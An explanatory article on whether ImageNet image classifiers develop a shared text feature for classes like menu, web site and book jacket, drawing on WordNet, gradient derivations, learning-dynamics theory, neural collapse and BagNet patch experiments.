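# Text in images as a feature shared across the classes of an image classifier

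## Image classifiers, their classes and the question of shared text features

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Each label, such as "menu" or "tabby cat", is called a *class*. Most present-day classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than from descriptions written by a programmer. Researchers who examine trained networks often find that a network responds to some classes in similar ways or mistakes one for another. This is hardly surprising for breeds of dog, but it is more surprising for menus, web pages and book jackets, which differ in shape, size and use. A classifier may represent these three classes alike because they all contain text, meaning lettering visible in the picture itself and not a caption stored alongside it.

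### From pixels to probabilities

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. In a convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, the first layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the corresponding pixel values, adds up the products and typically replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is an *activation*, a number that is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. A *unit* is a single neuron or channel, with one activation at each position where the network applies it. A unit for vertical edges, for example, has high activations along the spine of a book and low ones over clear sky. The next layer applies its own filters to these activations, and the layer after that does the same with the new activations.

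The early layers of an image classifier serve nearly every class. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how this changes in later layers. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves. They trained an eight-layer network on one half, copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell more noticeably from the fourth layer to the seventh, partly because the cut separated units that had adapted to one another, and in layers six and seven mainly because the features had become specific to the original classes. The experiment did not test for text features, but a feature that serves all classes with lettering and no others would presumably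 sit somewhere in this transition, since lettering is more complicated than an edge and less specific than a menu.

At the top of the network stands one output for each class. By then the network has usually averaged each unit's activations over all positions, or combined them in some other way, into a list of values $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for the whole image. The *logit* of class $c$, its score before the scores become probabilities, is a weighted sum of these values:

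$$z_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j$$

Training sets the weights $w_{cj}$ and the constant $b_c$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Suppose a classifier had only three classes and gave a picture a logit of 2 for menu, 1 for book jacket and 0 for tabby cat. The probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If another activation, which responds to lettering, adds 2 to the logits of both menu and book jacket, the probabilities become 72, 27 and 1 per cent. The cat is now very unlikely, but menu is still 2.7 times as probable as book jacket. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so evidence that raises both logits equally doesn't help the classifier choose between the two classes.

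### Features, groups and three ways of responding to text

The added activation in this example comes from a *feature*, a property of the image that the network represents either in one unit or in a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations across many units. Fur, for example, might correspond to high activation in two units and low activation in a third, none of which represents fur by itself. A *text feature* is active when an image shows text. A *shared feature* is evidence for several classes, as the text feature above was for menu and book jacket, and as stripes could be for zebra and tiger.

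A *class group* is a set of classes that a network represents alike or confuses with one another. ImageNet's thirteen cats, from tabby to cheetah, are a likely case. Classes can meet one of these conditions without the other. For example, a network could give menus and book jackets nearly the same activations and still hardly ever confuse them, if the weights into the logits pick up the small difference that remains. So the fact that a network rarely confuses two classes is weak evidence that it represents them differently.

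A network's abilities are also easy to overestimate. A unit with high activations on photographs of menus may be responding only to strokes, meaning short, thin, high-contrast lines at a regular spacing, in which case a picket fence or a bare hedge should activate it too. It may instead detect *text presence*, the fact that an image shows lettering, whatever the lettering says. Such a unit should respond to a page in an unfamiliar script or to a row of scrambled letters, but not to the fence. Or the network may extract *text content*, what the lettering says, so that "soup of the day" and "chapter one" lead to different outputs even in the same typeface and layout. All three give the same high activation on ordinary photographs of menus, so only pictures chosen to separate them can show which one is responsible. Text presence is enough for menu, web site and book jacket to form a group on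 account of their lettering, even if the network cannot read the words.

Some models do read text in images. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and marked the objects that a person can identify only by reading text in the picture. Of the images with a single label, 284 were of this kind. Models trained on images and language together scored about 6 to 16 percentage points higher on these than on single-label images in general. EffNetV2, a classifier trained conventionally on labelled images, scored 6.7 points lower, a gap of about 19 images, but still classified 82 per cent of them correctly. It may be able to use the lettering, but it seems more likely that the object's shape and surroundings reveal more than the annotators supposed.

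*Ablation* means switching off chosen units or features in a network to see what it can no longer do. If setting one unit to zero severely impairs the network's recognition of menus but not of cats, the unit matters for menus, though this alone does not show that it responds to lettering. When a feature is spread across many units, researchers may use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. One of these features might be active only on lettering, even if no single unit is. A *circuit* is the subset of a network's connections that suffices for a given behaviour. A circuit for menus might run from stroke units through a text unit to the menu logit. Researchers could test it by removing everything else and checking whether the network still recognises menus.

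### The classes that carry text

ImageNet holds more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories, according to *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017). Most experiments use the smaller set from a 2012 competition, with 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images. ImageNet's official class list, *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, includes menu, web site, book jacket, comic book, crossword puzzle, street sign and packet, and text is common in images of all of these. Lettering also appears on scoreboards, envelopes, pill bottles and shop fronts. The list has no "text" class, so no label marks an image as containing lettering, and any text feature a network develops is a by-product of learning to tell the labelled classes apart.

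ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into numbered entries and links each entry to a more general one. The University of Hamburg's *Synset omw.06359193-n* lists "web site" under 06359193, the same digits ImageNet uses, so readers can look up where an ImageNet class belongs in WordNet.

ImageNet's menu class is unusual because it is officially a food. Open English Wordnet (2024), a continuation of WordNet, lists four senses of the noun, including a restaurant's list of dishes and "the dishes making up a meal". ImageNet's menu has the number 07565083. The Danish wordnet DanNet records the restaurant's list as number 06492939 in the older WordNet numbering, so that sense cannot be ImageNet's menu. Numbers shift a little between editions, but only the meal sense has a number near 07565083. In CSC's *WordNet*, the parent of ImageNet's menu is "fare",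 whose parent is "food, nutrient", and its siblings include diet and ration.

The photographs probably do not follow the definition. Volkov and colleagues point out that an ImageNet label typically reflects the search query that retrieved the picture, and a search for "menu" will return printed cards whichever sense the compilers meant. The restaurant sense would not have put menus in a category for things with writing on them either. In BEHAVIOR, a Stanford knowledge base that displays WordNet's links, that sense leads up through bill, list, database, information and message to communication.

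Web site and book jacket have quite different parents. Open English Wordnet files web site under communication but defines it as "a computer connected to the internet that maintains a series of web pages", and its parent's number is in the range for man-made objects. A photograph labelled "web site" shows a page on a screen, not the computer that serves it. ConceptNet lists book jacket, under *en book jacket (n, communication)*, as a kind of jacket. In DanNet, the parent of jacket is wrapping, and the only sibling of book jacket is record jacket.

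ImageNet has no text category, though the numbering of its classes could suggest one. Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k*, a widely used copy of the dataset, indexes the classes from zero in the order of their WordNet numbers. Web site, comic book, crossword puzzle, street sign, traffic light, book jacket and menu therefore have the consecutive indices 916 to 922. In a table of a network's confusions that follows this order, errors among text-bearing classes would appear as a block. But the run includes traffic light, which is not a text-bearing class, while packet, which is one, is more than two hundred places away. The order also has no influence on training, since shuffling the outputs together with their labels leaves the learning problem unchanged.

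### When a network's grouping departs from WordNet

WordNet is somewhat useful for predicting which classes networks confuse. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* reports that ordering the classes by WordNet reveals the same groups as the confusions of trained classifiers, even though their training did not use the hierarchy. This is to be expected among dogs and birds, where related classes largely look alike, but among man-made objects WordNet's groupings often don't match appearance. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks built by merging ImageNet classes, modifies the WordNet hierarchy because it groups things by meaning rather than appearance. WordNet's broad categories also overlap; for example, "covering" and "commodity" share 49 ImageNet classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) defines its own groups because classes that look alike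 are often far apart in WordNet.

A network that groups menu with book jacket instead of the food classes departs from the official taxonomy, but whether this is an error depends on what the labels mean. A *core feature* is part of what the class label means, as the grid of squares is for a crossword puzzle. A *spurious feature* occurs with a label in the training data but isn't part of its meaning. A price tag on the shelf would be spurious for packets if most photographs of them happened to come from shops. There is a good case that text is core for book jackets, since WordNet's definition, which DanNet reproduces, mentions "a jacket on which promotional information is usually printed". The case is weaker for packets, because a blank packet is still a packet. If one followed WordNet in treating a menu as a meal, text would be spurious for that class, which is absurd because its photographs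 mostly show printed menus. The official entry therefore can't settle the question alone, and in practice one needs images that show the object without lettering or lettering without the object.

There is some evidence against assuming that networks do form a text group. Serre Lab's *Book jacket (921)* is a page from a tool that breaks down a classifier's evidence for each class into visual "concepts", patterns that recur across the images. The page shows ten concepts for book jacket, four of which are important, meaning that each is the leading concept for at least ten images. It lists no similar concepts in any other class, including menu and web site. A shared text feature is still possible, because a concept may combine lettering with whatever usually surrounds it, such as a title above a portrait on a jacket or prices in a column on a menu. Two such combinations can fail to match even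 if the same text unit contributes to both.

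## Why training favours one text feature for many classes

ImageNet has no label for text, so any reason to expect a shared text feature must come from how a classifier learns its ordinary classes. A few lines of algebra give such a reason. It is less certain that the feature also makes menus, web sites and book jackets a lasting group, because the final stage of training may separate these classes again.

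### The training signal on a text feature

For each training image, the network computes a probability for every class. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows as $p_y$ falls. Training changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

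Raising the logit of the correct class lowers the loss at a rate of $1-p_y$, while raising the logit of any other class $c$ increases the loss at a rate of $p_c$. Since an activation $a_j$ contributes $w_{cj}a_j$ to each logit, its total effect is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = w_{yj} - \sum_c p_c\,w_{cj}$$

This is the training signal on feature $j$. If it is positive, a higher activation would have reduced the loss, so training adjusts the earlier layers to make the feature respond more strongly to such images.

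Suppose a text feature has weight $w$ into the logits of menu, web site and book jacket, and zero into all others. For an image from any of these three classes, the training signal to the feature is $w(1-P_{\text{text}})$, where $P_{\text{text}}$ is the total probability the network gives to the three classes. For a tabby cat it is $-wP_{\text{text}}$, so training suppresses the feature on cats in proportion to the probability the network wrongly gives to the text classes. On images from the text classes, training strengthens the feature until the network places the image in the group, and then stops, even if the network gives all three classes equal probability.

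Training naturally produces the equal weights. Suppose a network's weights from the text feature start at zero, and it trains on one image from each of the three text classes, all with the same activation $a$ of that feature. The menu image raises the menu weight in proportion to $a(1-p_{\text{menu}})$, and each of the other two images lowers it in proportion to $a\,p_{\text{menu}}$. If the three classes have equal probabilities, the net change is $a(1-3p_{\text{menu}})$, which is again $a(1-P_{\text{text}})$. In a classifier with 1,000 equally probable classes, this is $0.997a$, while the weight into the tabby cat logit changes by $-0.003a$.

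The following table shows the effect of adding the same amount to the logits of three text classes in a 1,000-class classifier, with all other logits kept at 0.

| Added to each text logit | Joint probability of the text classes | Probability of each | Remaining signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.997$w$ |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.86$w$ |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.45$w$ |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10$w$ |
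| 10 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.01$w$ |

Adding 8 reduces the loss on a menu photograph from 6.91 to 1.20. However strong the feature becomes, the loss cannot fall below $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, because text presence does not distinguish among the three classes, which include menus and web sites. Text presence alone can thus remove more than four fifths of the initial loss on these images.

Other features have to distinguish between the classes in the group, and training corrects their errors more strongly once the network has learned the group. For example, a feature with weight $v$ into the menu logit alone might respond to columns of prices but also, wrongly, to some web sites. Its training signal on those web sites is $-v\,p_{\text{menu}}$. This is $-0.001v$ at the start and $-0.30v$ after the text feature has added 8 to the group's logits, so the correction becomes 300 times as strong.

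The algebra applies to any property that the three classes share and most other classes lack, which might be regular strokes or a pale rectangle filled with small marks. A lettering feature has some advantage over a stroke feature, because the stroke feature also responds to fences and receives a negative signal there. But that signal is weak if other features already identify the fence, so a fairly crude stroke detector could remain after training. There is even less reason to expect the network to extract the content of the text, since it can obtain the whole reduction in the example without recognising any words.

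### One shared detector or three copies

Weight decay, a common addition to training, discourages a network from responding to this signal with three separate lettering detectors, one for each class. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this encourages a network's outputs to share neurons. The proof covers homogeneous activation functions, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, has this property.

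One lettering detector shared across classes incurs a smaller weight penalty than a separate copy for each class. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so training can reduce the penalty by rebalancing the two. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, the smallest value this rebalancing can reach is the length of the incoming weight vector times the length of the outgoing one. Suppose a lettering detector has incoming length 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 to each class that uses it. One detector for all three text classes then has a minimum penalty of $\sqrt{1+1+1}$, about 1.73, whereas three copies with one outgoing weight each have a total minimum penalty of 3.

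A shared detector also learns from more images. In ImageNet, a detector for lettering on menus alone would have about 1,280 positive examples, while one shared across three classes would have about 3,840.

Torralba, Murphy and Freeman (2007), in *Sharing Visual Features for Multiclass and Multiview Object Detection*, measured savings of both kinds in an older type of system. They built object detectors from decision stumps, each of which checks whether one image measurement exceeds a threshold and adjusts a class's score accordingly. In each round of training, their algorithm chose a stump and the classes that would share it. On an artificial problem with nine classes, 17 shared stumps performed as well as 63 unshared ones. On photographs of up to 29 kinds of object, the number of features needed for a given performance grew roughly logarithmically with the number of classes, rather than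 linearly as it did when each class had its own detector. In an experiment with 12 kinds of object, each feature was used for 5.4 classes on average, and sharing improved performance about as much as doubling the training data.

One of their experiments gave a result similar to the algebra. They trained a joint system to find faces and recognise the emotion each face expressed. The first five features it selected were shared by all the emotions, so they helped to separate faces from the background but did not help to distinguish one expression from another. A text feature would likewise help to separate menus and web sites from images without text, but not from each other.

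The results give less support to the idea that the shared feature must be lettering. When the algorithm trained a traffic sign detector on its own, it chose pieces of the sign as features, but when it trained the same detector jointly with 20 others, it chose generic arrangements of edges. Computer screens and posters both often show text, yet Torralba and colleagues suggest using "edges in a rectangular arrangement" to separate them from the background.

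Sharing also has drawbacks. A shared feature is less informative about any single class, so each class needs more features, and classes with many features in common are more likely to be confused. With enough training data and enough features, the separate detectors performed as well as the shared ones. The algorithm searched for sets of classes that could share a stump, which ordinary network training does not do. A large network has plenty of units, so the argument for sharing there probably depends more on weight decay and the limited number of images per class.

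### Why the shared distinction comes first

The order in which a network learns things depends on more than the gradient at a single moment. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives this order exactly for a simplified network. The network's input identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output predicts the item's properties, such as "can fly". It has one hidden layer and is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. Training starts from small random weights and minimises the squared error of the predictions.

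The solution relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits the table of items and properties into *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and its singular value $s$ measures how much of the table it accounts for. If $a$ is the strength the network has so far given to a mode, learning follows an S-shaped curve that solves

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

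where $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because the weights on either side of the hidden layer grow in proportion to each other, and both start out small. From a small initial strength $\varepsilon$, a mode approaches full strength after a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a network learns the properties of four items: a menu, a web site, a book jacket and a fish. The first three share the property "has text", and each of the four also has one property of its own, such as prices for the menu and fins for the fish. Apart from a common scale factor, the singular values of this table of items and properties are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The mode with the value 2 covers the three text items equally and leaves out the fish. If every mode starts at a strength of 0.001, this mode reaches half its final strength at $1.90\tau$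 and the others at $3.45\tau$, so the network learns the shared distinction in about half the time it needs for the others. At $2.5\tau$, the shared mode has 92 per cent of its final strength and the others have 13 per cent.

In between, the network makes characteristic mistakes. The shared mode on its own correctly predicts "has text" for all three items, but it also assigns each item one third of the properties that belong only to the others. For example, it partly predicts that a web site has prices and that a menu wraps a book. Saxe and colleagues describe the same effect in an example with animals and plants, where the network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises for a while before it falls. One third is close to the probability of 0.30 that the classifier above gives each text class when its only information is that the image shows text.

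The head start grows with the number of text items. For $n$ items the shared singular value is $\sqrt{n+1}$, so eight items would give a value of 3. The head start also depends on depth, since a network with a single layer of weights learns all the modes at about the same time.

The group need not follow a taxonomy either. Saxe and colleagues point out that a property such as male or female can link items from distant branches of a hierarchy, and that the network represents such links too. Lettering would do this in WordNet, which files ImageNet's menu under food. But a network may fail to pick out a group at all if its shared properties are too common elsewhere. For a group of $K_o$ items with $K_f$ properties in common, among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties altogether, the theory defines the *coherence*

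$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a shared property inside the group and $q$ its probability outside. The network does not learn groups with a coherence of 1 or less. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, 40 items with 40 common properties pass this threshold even if the first fraction is only 1. Text classes are fewer than that, and lettering probably amounts to a handful of properties, so the group would have to rely on a small $q$. In other words, lettering would have to be rare in the photographs of other classes.

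An image classifier differs from this model because it is nonlinear, receives pixels rather than the identity of an item, and has no "has text" output to predict. The theory also assumes uncorrelated inputs, whereas photographs of menus and web sites have much in common before any learning. The last two differences do not stop the shared mode from growing fastest at first. The singular values stay the same if the properties become the inputs and the items become the labels, and the term for correlations among the inputs is negligible while the weights are small. Later in training, the simple formula for the learning time no longer holds.

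Later work has removed some of the other restrictions. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed networks with gates that switch pathways on and off, and so can compute nonlinear functions. They found an implicit bias towards shared representations, because pathways that serve several purposes learn faster than more specialised ones. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) extends the theory to infinitely wide nonlinear networks and finds that ReLU makes learning depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. This may favour a text feature, since lettering is in the images and not in the labels. The paper also shows that a convolutional network trained on images of simple shapes develops in ways that earlier theories did not capture, so the factor of two in the example is not a forecast for ImageNet.

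*Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports direct evidence that image classifiers learn to separate large superclasses before they learn to separate the classes within them. These superclasses come from hypernyms, which are more general terms, as "dog" is for "beagle". Menu, web site and book jacket have no close hypernym in common, so the finding supports the theory but does not show that classifiers also separate a group of text classes from the rest early in training.

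### Equal spacing at the end of training

The theory so far suggests that text classes should lie close together in the network's representation. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found a tendency in the opposite direction. They trained 480 networks of three common designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, including ImageNet, and kept training them long after they classified nearly every training image correctly. In this final phase, the last-layer activations of all training images in a class converged towards a single point, the class mean, and the class means moved towards equal spacing.

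When the average of all the class means is subtracted from each class mean, the resulting vectors approach equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes this is about $-0.001$, so the angle is almost a right angle. Menu would then be exactly as far from book jacket as from tabby cat. Papyan and colleagues conclude that no pair of classes would be more prone to confusion than any other, so the last layer would not group the text classes together.

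This is consistent with the gradient derivation. As $P_{\text{text}}$ approaches 1, the signal on the shared feature disappears, but the features that separate menus from web sites continue to receive a signal until the correct class has nearly all the probability. A network may therefore group the text classes early in training and separate them later. Similarly, *Hypernym Bias* reports that its superclasses show some aspects of neural collapse earlier than the original classes do.

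Neural collapse also complicates the search for a text feature. Suppose the class means are perfectly spaced and have length 1. The sum of the means for menu, web site and book jacket then has a dot product of about 0.998 with each of those three means and about $-0.003$ with the mean of every other class. A direction for "text class" therefore exists even when the network does not group these classes. The same method produces a direction for menu, tabby cat and traffic light, or for any other three classes. A direction that separates text classes from the rest is therefore weak evidence for a text feature unless it also responds to lettering in new kinds of image.

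Real ImageNet classifiers may fall short of equal spacing. Papyan and colleagues tracked the spread of the cosines over all pairs of classes, and twenty text classes would account for only 190 of the 499,500 pairs that 1,000 classes form. If all 190 had a cosine of 0.5 and every other pair were perfectly spaced, the standard deviation over all pairs would be only about 0.01. The class means also describe training images. At the end of training, the ImageNet networks classified only 50 to 64 per cent of test images correctly, and the spacing of the training means does not determine which wrong classes the rest end up in.

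Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the labels alone determine the final arrangement of the activations. In one experiment, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, had the same label. The activations of a ResNet trained on these five labels collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each cluster still consisted of two smaller ones that corresponded to the original classes. Clustering the activations automatically recovered the ten classes well enough for a simple classifier to reach 93 per cent accuracy on test images. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

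Their opposite experiment is closer to the case of text. They split each class at random into two, which gave 20 labels for ten kinds of picture. Early in training the activations moved towards ten clusters. By the end the two halves of a class still lay closer together than unrelated classes, although the difference had shrunk. Similar pictures can therefore keep the activations for different labels close together even when training rewards the network for separating them. Random halves of one class are an extreme case because nothing in the pictures distinguishes them, whereas a menu differs from a web site in many ways besides its wording, so any closeness that remains between text classes is probably weaker.

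The finer structure may also depend on the design of the network. In the experiment with merged classes, Yang and colleagues observed it in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs could therefore place menus and book jackets at different distances from each other in the last layer, even if both have a text feature in an earlier layer.

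## Book jackets recognised from patches of lettering

The theory of training predicts that lettering should raise the scores of several classes at once, but this does not show that any trained classifier relies on lettering. Such reliance is hard to check in an ordinary network because an activation in a late layer depends on a large part of the image, so the effect of one letter can depend on everything around it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, avoided this difficulty by building a classifier that uses only small patches of the image and lets one calculate exactly how much each patch contributed to the result.

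### A classifier limited to small patches

The classifier, BagNet, is a variant of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with fifty layers. Many of the filters in ResNet-50 combine each position with its eight neighbours, so every further layer widens the area an activation depends on. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of these with filters that cover a single position. In BagNet-33, each activation in the top layer depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. They also trained versions with squares 17 and 9 pixels wide. The input images are 224 pixels wide, so even the largest square covers about 2 per cent of the picture.

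For each patch $p$, the network computes 2,048 activations $a_j(p)$ and a score for every class. The logit of class $c$ is the average of these scores over all $N$ patches:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\Big(b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j(p)\Big)$$

An ordinary ResNet-50 ends with the same formula, but its $a_j(p)$ can depend on the whole image. In a BagNet, a patch adds the same amount to the logit wherever it lies and whatever the rest of the image contains. The name refers to "bag-of-features" models, an older approach that counted local patterns in an image and ignored their arrangement. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a complete bicycle would.

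This is enough for good results on ImageNet. BagNet-33 placed the correct label among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6 per cent of images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as for AlexNet, an influential early network that had no such restriction. However, this "top-5" measure is rather lenient for text classes. If a network could detect only whether text was present, and ranked menu, web site, book jacket, comic book, crossword puzzle, street sign and packet in random order above all other classes, it would still have the correct class among its top five for 71 per cent of images from these seven classes.

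Brendel and Bethge discarded the size of each patch's score in BagNet-33, replacing the score with one if it exceeded a threshold and with zero otherwise. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 per cent of the original. Moderate evidence from many patches can therefore give a class a high score, which should favour text classes when print covers much of the picture.

### Lettering on covers, T-shirts and web sites

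To find out what counts as evidence for a class, Brendel and Bethge ran the BagNets on all ImageNet validation images and picked the patches with the highest scores for that class. They showed seven patches from images with the class label and seven from images with other labels. They report that the networks recognise book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, and so confuse it with text on T-shirts and websites.

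Other classes gave similar results. The networks often used typewriter keys as evidence for a handheld computer. They often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because many of the photographs show an angler holding up the catch. Fingers are clearly a spurious feature for a fish, while lettering is much more plausibly a core feature of book jackets, even though the networks found both in the same way.

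The book jacket result shows at most that BagNet-33 detects the presence of text. A patch 33 pixels wide can hold one large letter or a few small ones but not a title, so the model cannot connect the words of a title with one another. Brendel and Bethge did not test the book jacket score on fences or other dense strokes, so the score may not even depend on letters.

A confusing patch does not always cause its image to be misclassified. A patch from a web site can score very high for book jacket but even higher for web site. This would be the simplest case of a shared feature. The published patches do not show whether it happens, because Brendel and Bethge ranked them by their score for one class at a time. They released the trained networks, so anyone could compare the same patches' scores for book jacket, web site and menu.

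BagNet-33 classified a photograph from the class "miniskirt" as "book jacket", an error that Brendel and Bethge attribute to the very salient letters in the picture. Such errors can arise easily because the model averages scores over patches. Suppose that lettering fills a quarter of the patches, each of which scores 12 for book jacket and 0 for miniskirt, while every other patch scores 0 for book jacket and 3 for miniskirt. The logits are then 3 for book jacket and 2.25 for miniskirt, so book jacket is about twice as probable even though three quarters of the patches score higher for miniskirt.

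The same set of examples includes a picture of a cleaver that the network labelled "Granny Smith" because pieces of green cucumber in it have edges like those of an apple. The network mistook the cucumber for an apple. In the miniskirt photograph, the letters are real and the mistake was to treat them as evidence for a book, so the error alone does not show whether the text feature itself is at fault.

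VGG-16, an ordinary sixteen-layer network, also misclassified the miniskirt photograph. This suggests that the error is not limited to BagNets, but the evidence is a single picture, and Brendel and Bethge did not test whether removing the letters changed the classification.

### Do ordinary networks work in the same way?

A BagNet cannot use the outline of a book, so it may depend on lettering more than a less restricted network would. Brendel and Bethge made several comparisons between BagNets and ordinary networks, and VGG-16 was the closest match. The correlation between its logits and those of the BagNets was 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17 and 0.88 for 33. They regard this only as a first hint, since two networks can arrive at similar scores in different ways. Much of the correlation may also come from easy distinctions, since any two competent classifiers will give low scores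 to hundreds of animal classes when the picture is a menu.

The networks also tend to do badly on the same classes. Brendel and Bethge plotted BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy on each class against that of the ordinary networks and found a fairly consistent pattern. But this comparison shows only how often the networks misclassify each class, not which labels they give instead. VGG-16 and BagNet-33 could be equally accurate on book jackets even if one mistook them for web sites and the other for packets.

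Brendel and Bethge tested more directly whether BagNets and ordinary networks use the same parts of an image. They took the 100 squares, each 8 by 8 pixels, that contributed most to a BagNet's decision and masked them in the input to an ordinary network. These squares cover about 13 per cent of the image. For comparison, they also chose squares with methods that calculate each pixel's importance from inside the network being tested. DeepLIFT was the best of these methods. The table gives the average probability that remained for the network's leading class, so a lower number means the squares mattered more.

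| Network under test | Squares chosen by DeepLIFT | By BagNet-9 | By BagNet-17 | By BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The BagNets were better than DeepLIFT at finding the squares that another network relied on in nearly every case, even though only DeepLIFT had access to that network. If this also holds for book jackets, the lettering that dominates a BagNet's decision should matter to ordinary networks too. However, the averages do not separate individual classes, and the deeper networks kept considerably more of their confidence than VGG-16 did.

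The deeper networks also differ in how they combine evidence. In a BagNet, masking several distant parts of an image together changes a logit by exactly the sum of the changes from masking each part alone. If $\ell(x)$ is the logit for image $x$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to part $i$, then

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

Brendel and Bethge measured how closely other networks satisfy this equation. They divided each image into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. For VGG-16, the two sides of the equation nearly matched once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. The match was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks, where the effect of one part of the image depends more on the other parts. In VGG-16, letters on a skirt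 should therefore add nearly as much evidence for book jacket as letters on a cover. A deeper network could learn to discount letters surrounded by a skirt, but Brendel and Bethge did not test whether any does.

Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that roughly preserves local patterns. VGG-16's accuracy was 90.1 per cent on the original images and 79.4 per cent on the scrambled ones, many of which people found very hard to recognise. The algorithm does not work for ResNet or DenseNet, for reasons that were not fully understood, so there are no equivalent figures for them.

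### Lettering as texture and as shape

Results like these contributed to a widespread view that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture, whereas people use shape. The best-known evidence came from Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that networks usually chose the texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that this test was biased. The supposed textures contained pieces of contour and covered the background, which gave them more weight in a network that collects evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the objects' outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

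Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, rather than setting two cues against each other. They used 800 images from 16 everyday categories, such as airplanes, knives and ovens. They cut each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each.

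A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 83 per cent of its original accuracy on images without overall shape and 80 per cent on images with reduced texture, but only 28 per cent on images without local shape. People kept 76 per cent without local shape, a ResNet-50 trained with more recent methods kept 62, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. The texture figure needs some caution because, by their measures, the filter removed only about half of the fine detail.

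The finding doesn't contradict Brendel and Bethge, whose account of local features allows for parts of contours as well as surfaces. The pieces in the finer grid are about 37 pixels wide, so fewer than 3 per cent of 33-pixel patches fit inside one piece without crossing a cut, compared with a little under half in the coarser grid. A BagNet-33 would therefore presumably also classify coarsely shuffled images much better than finely shuffled ones, even though it ignores the arrangement of its patches.

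Lettering can count as both texture and local shape, which this debate treats as separate categories. Burgert and colleagues define texture by repetitive patterns and fine local variation, which describes a page of small print quite well. But an "R" is recognisable by its contour, which is local shape. The experiment did not include book jackets or menus, and the two treatments would probably affect them differently. The smoothing filter should smear small print and leave a large title legible, whereas shuffling 37-pixel pieces would cut up the title and leave much of the small print intact. If a network kept its accuracy on menus after smoothing but lost it on book jackets after shuffling, it could still be using a single text feature that depends on legible letters. Other cues and the size of the print could explain the difference.

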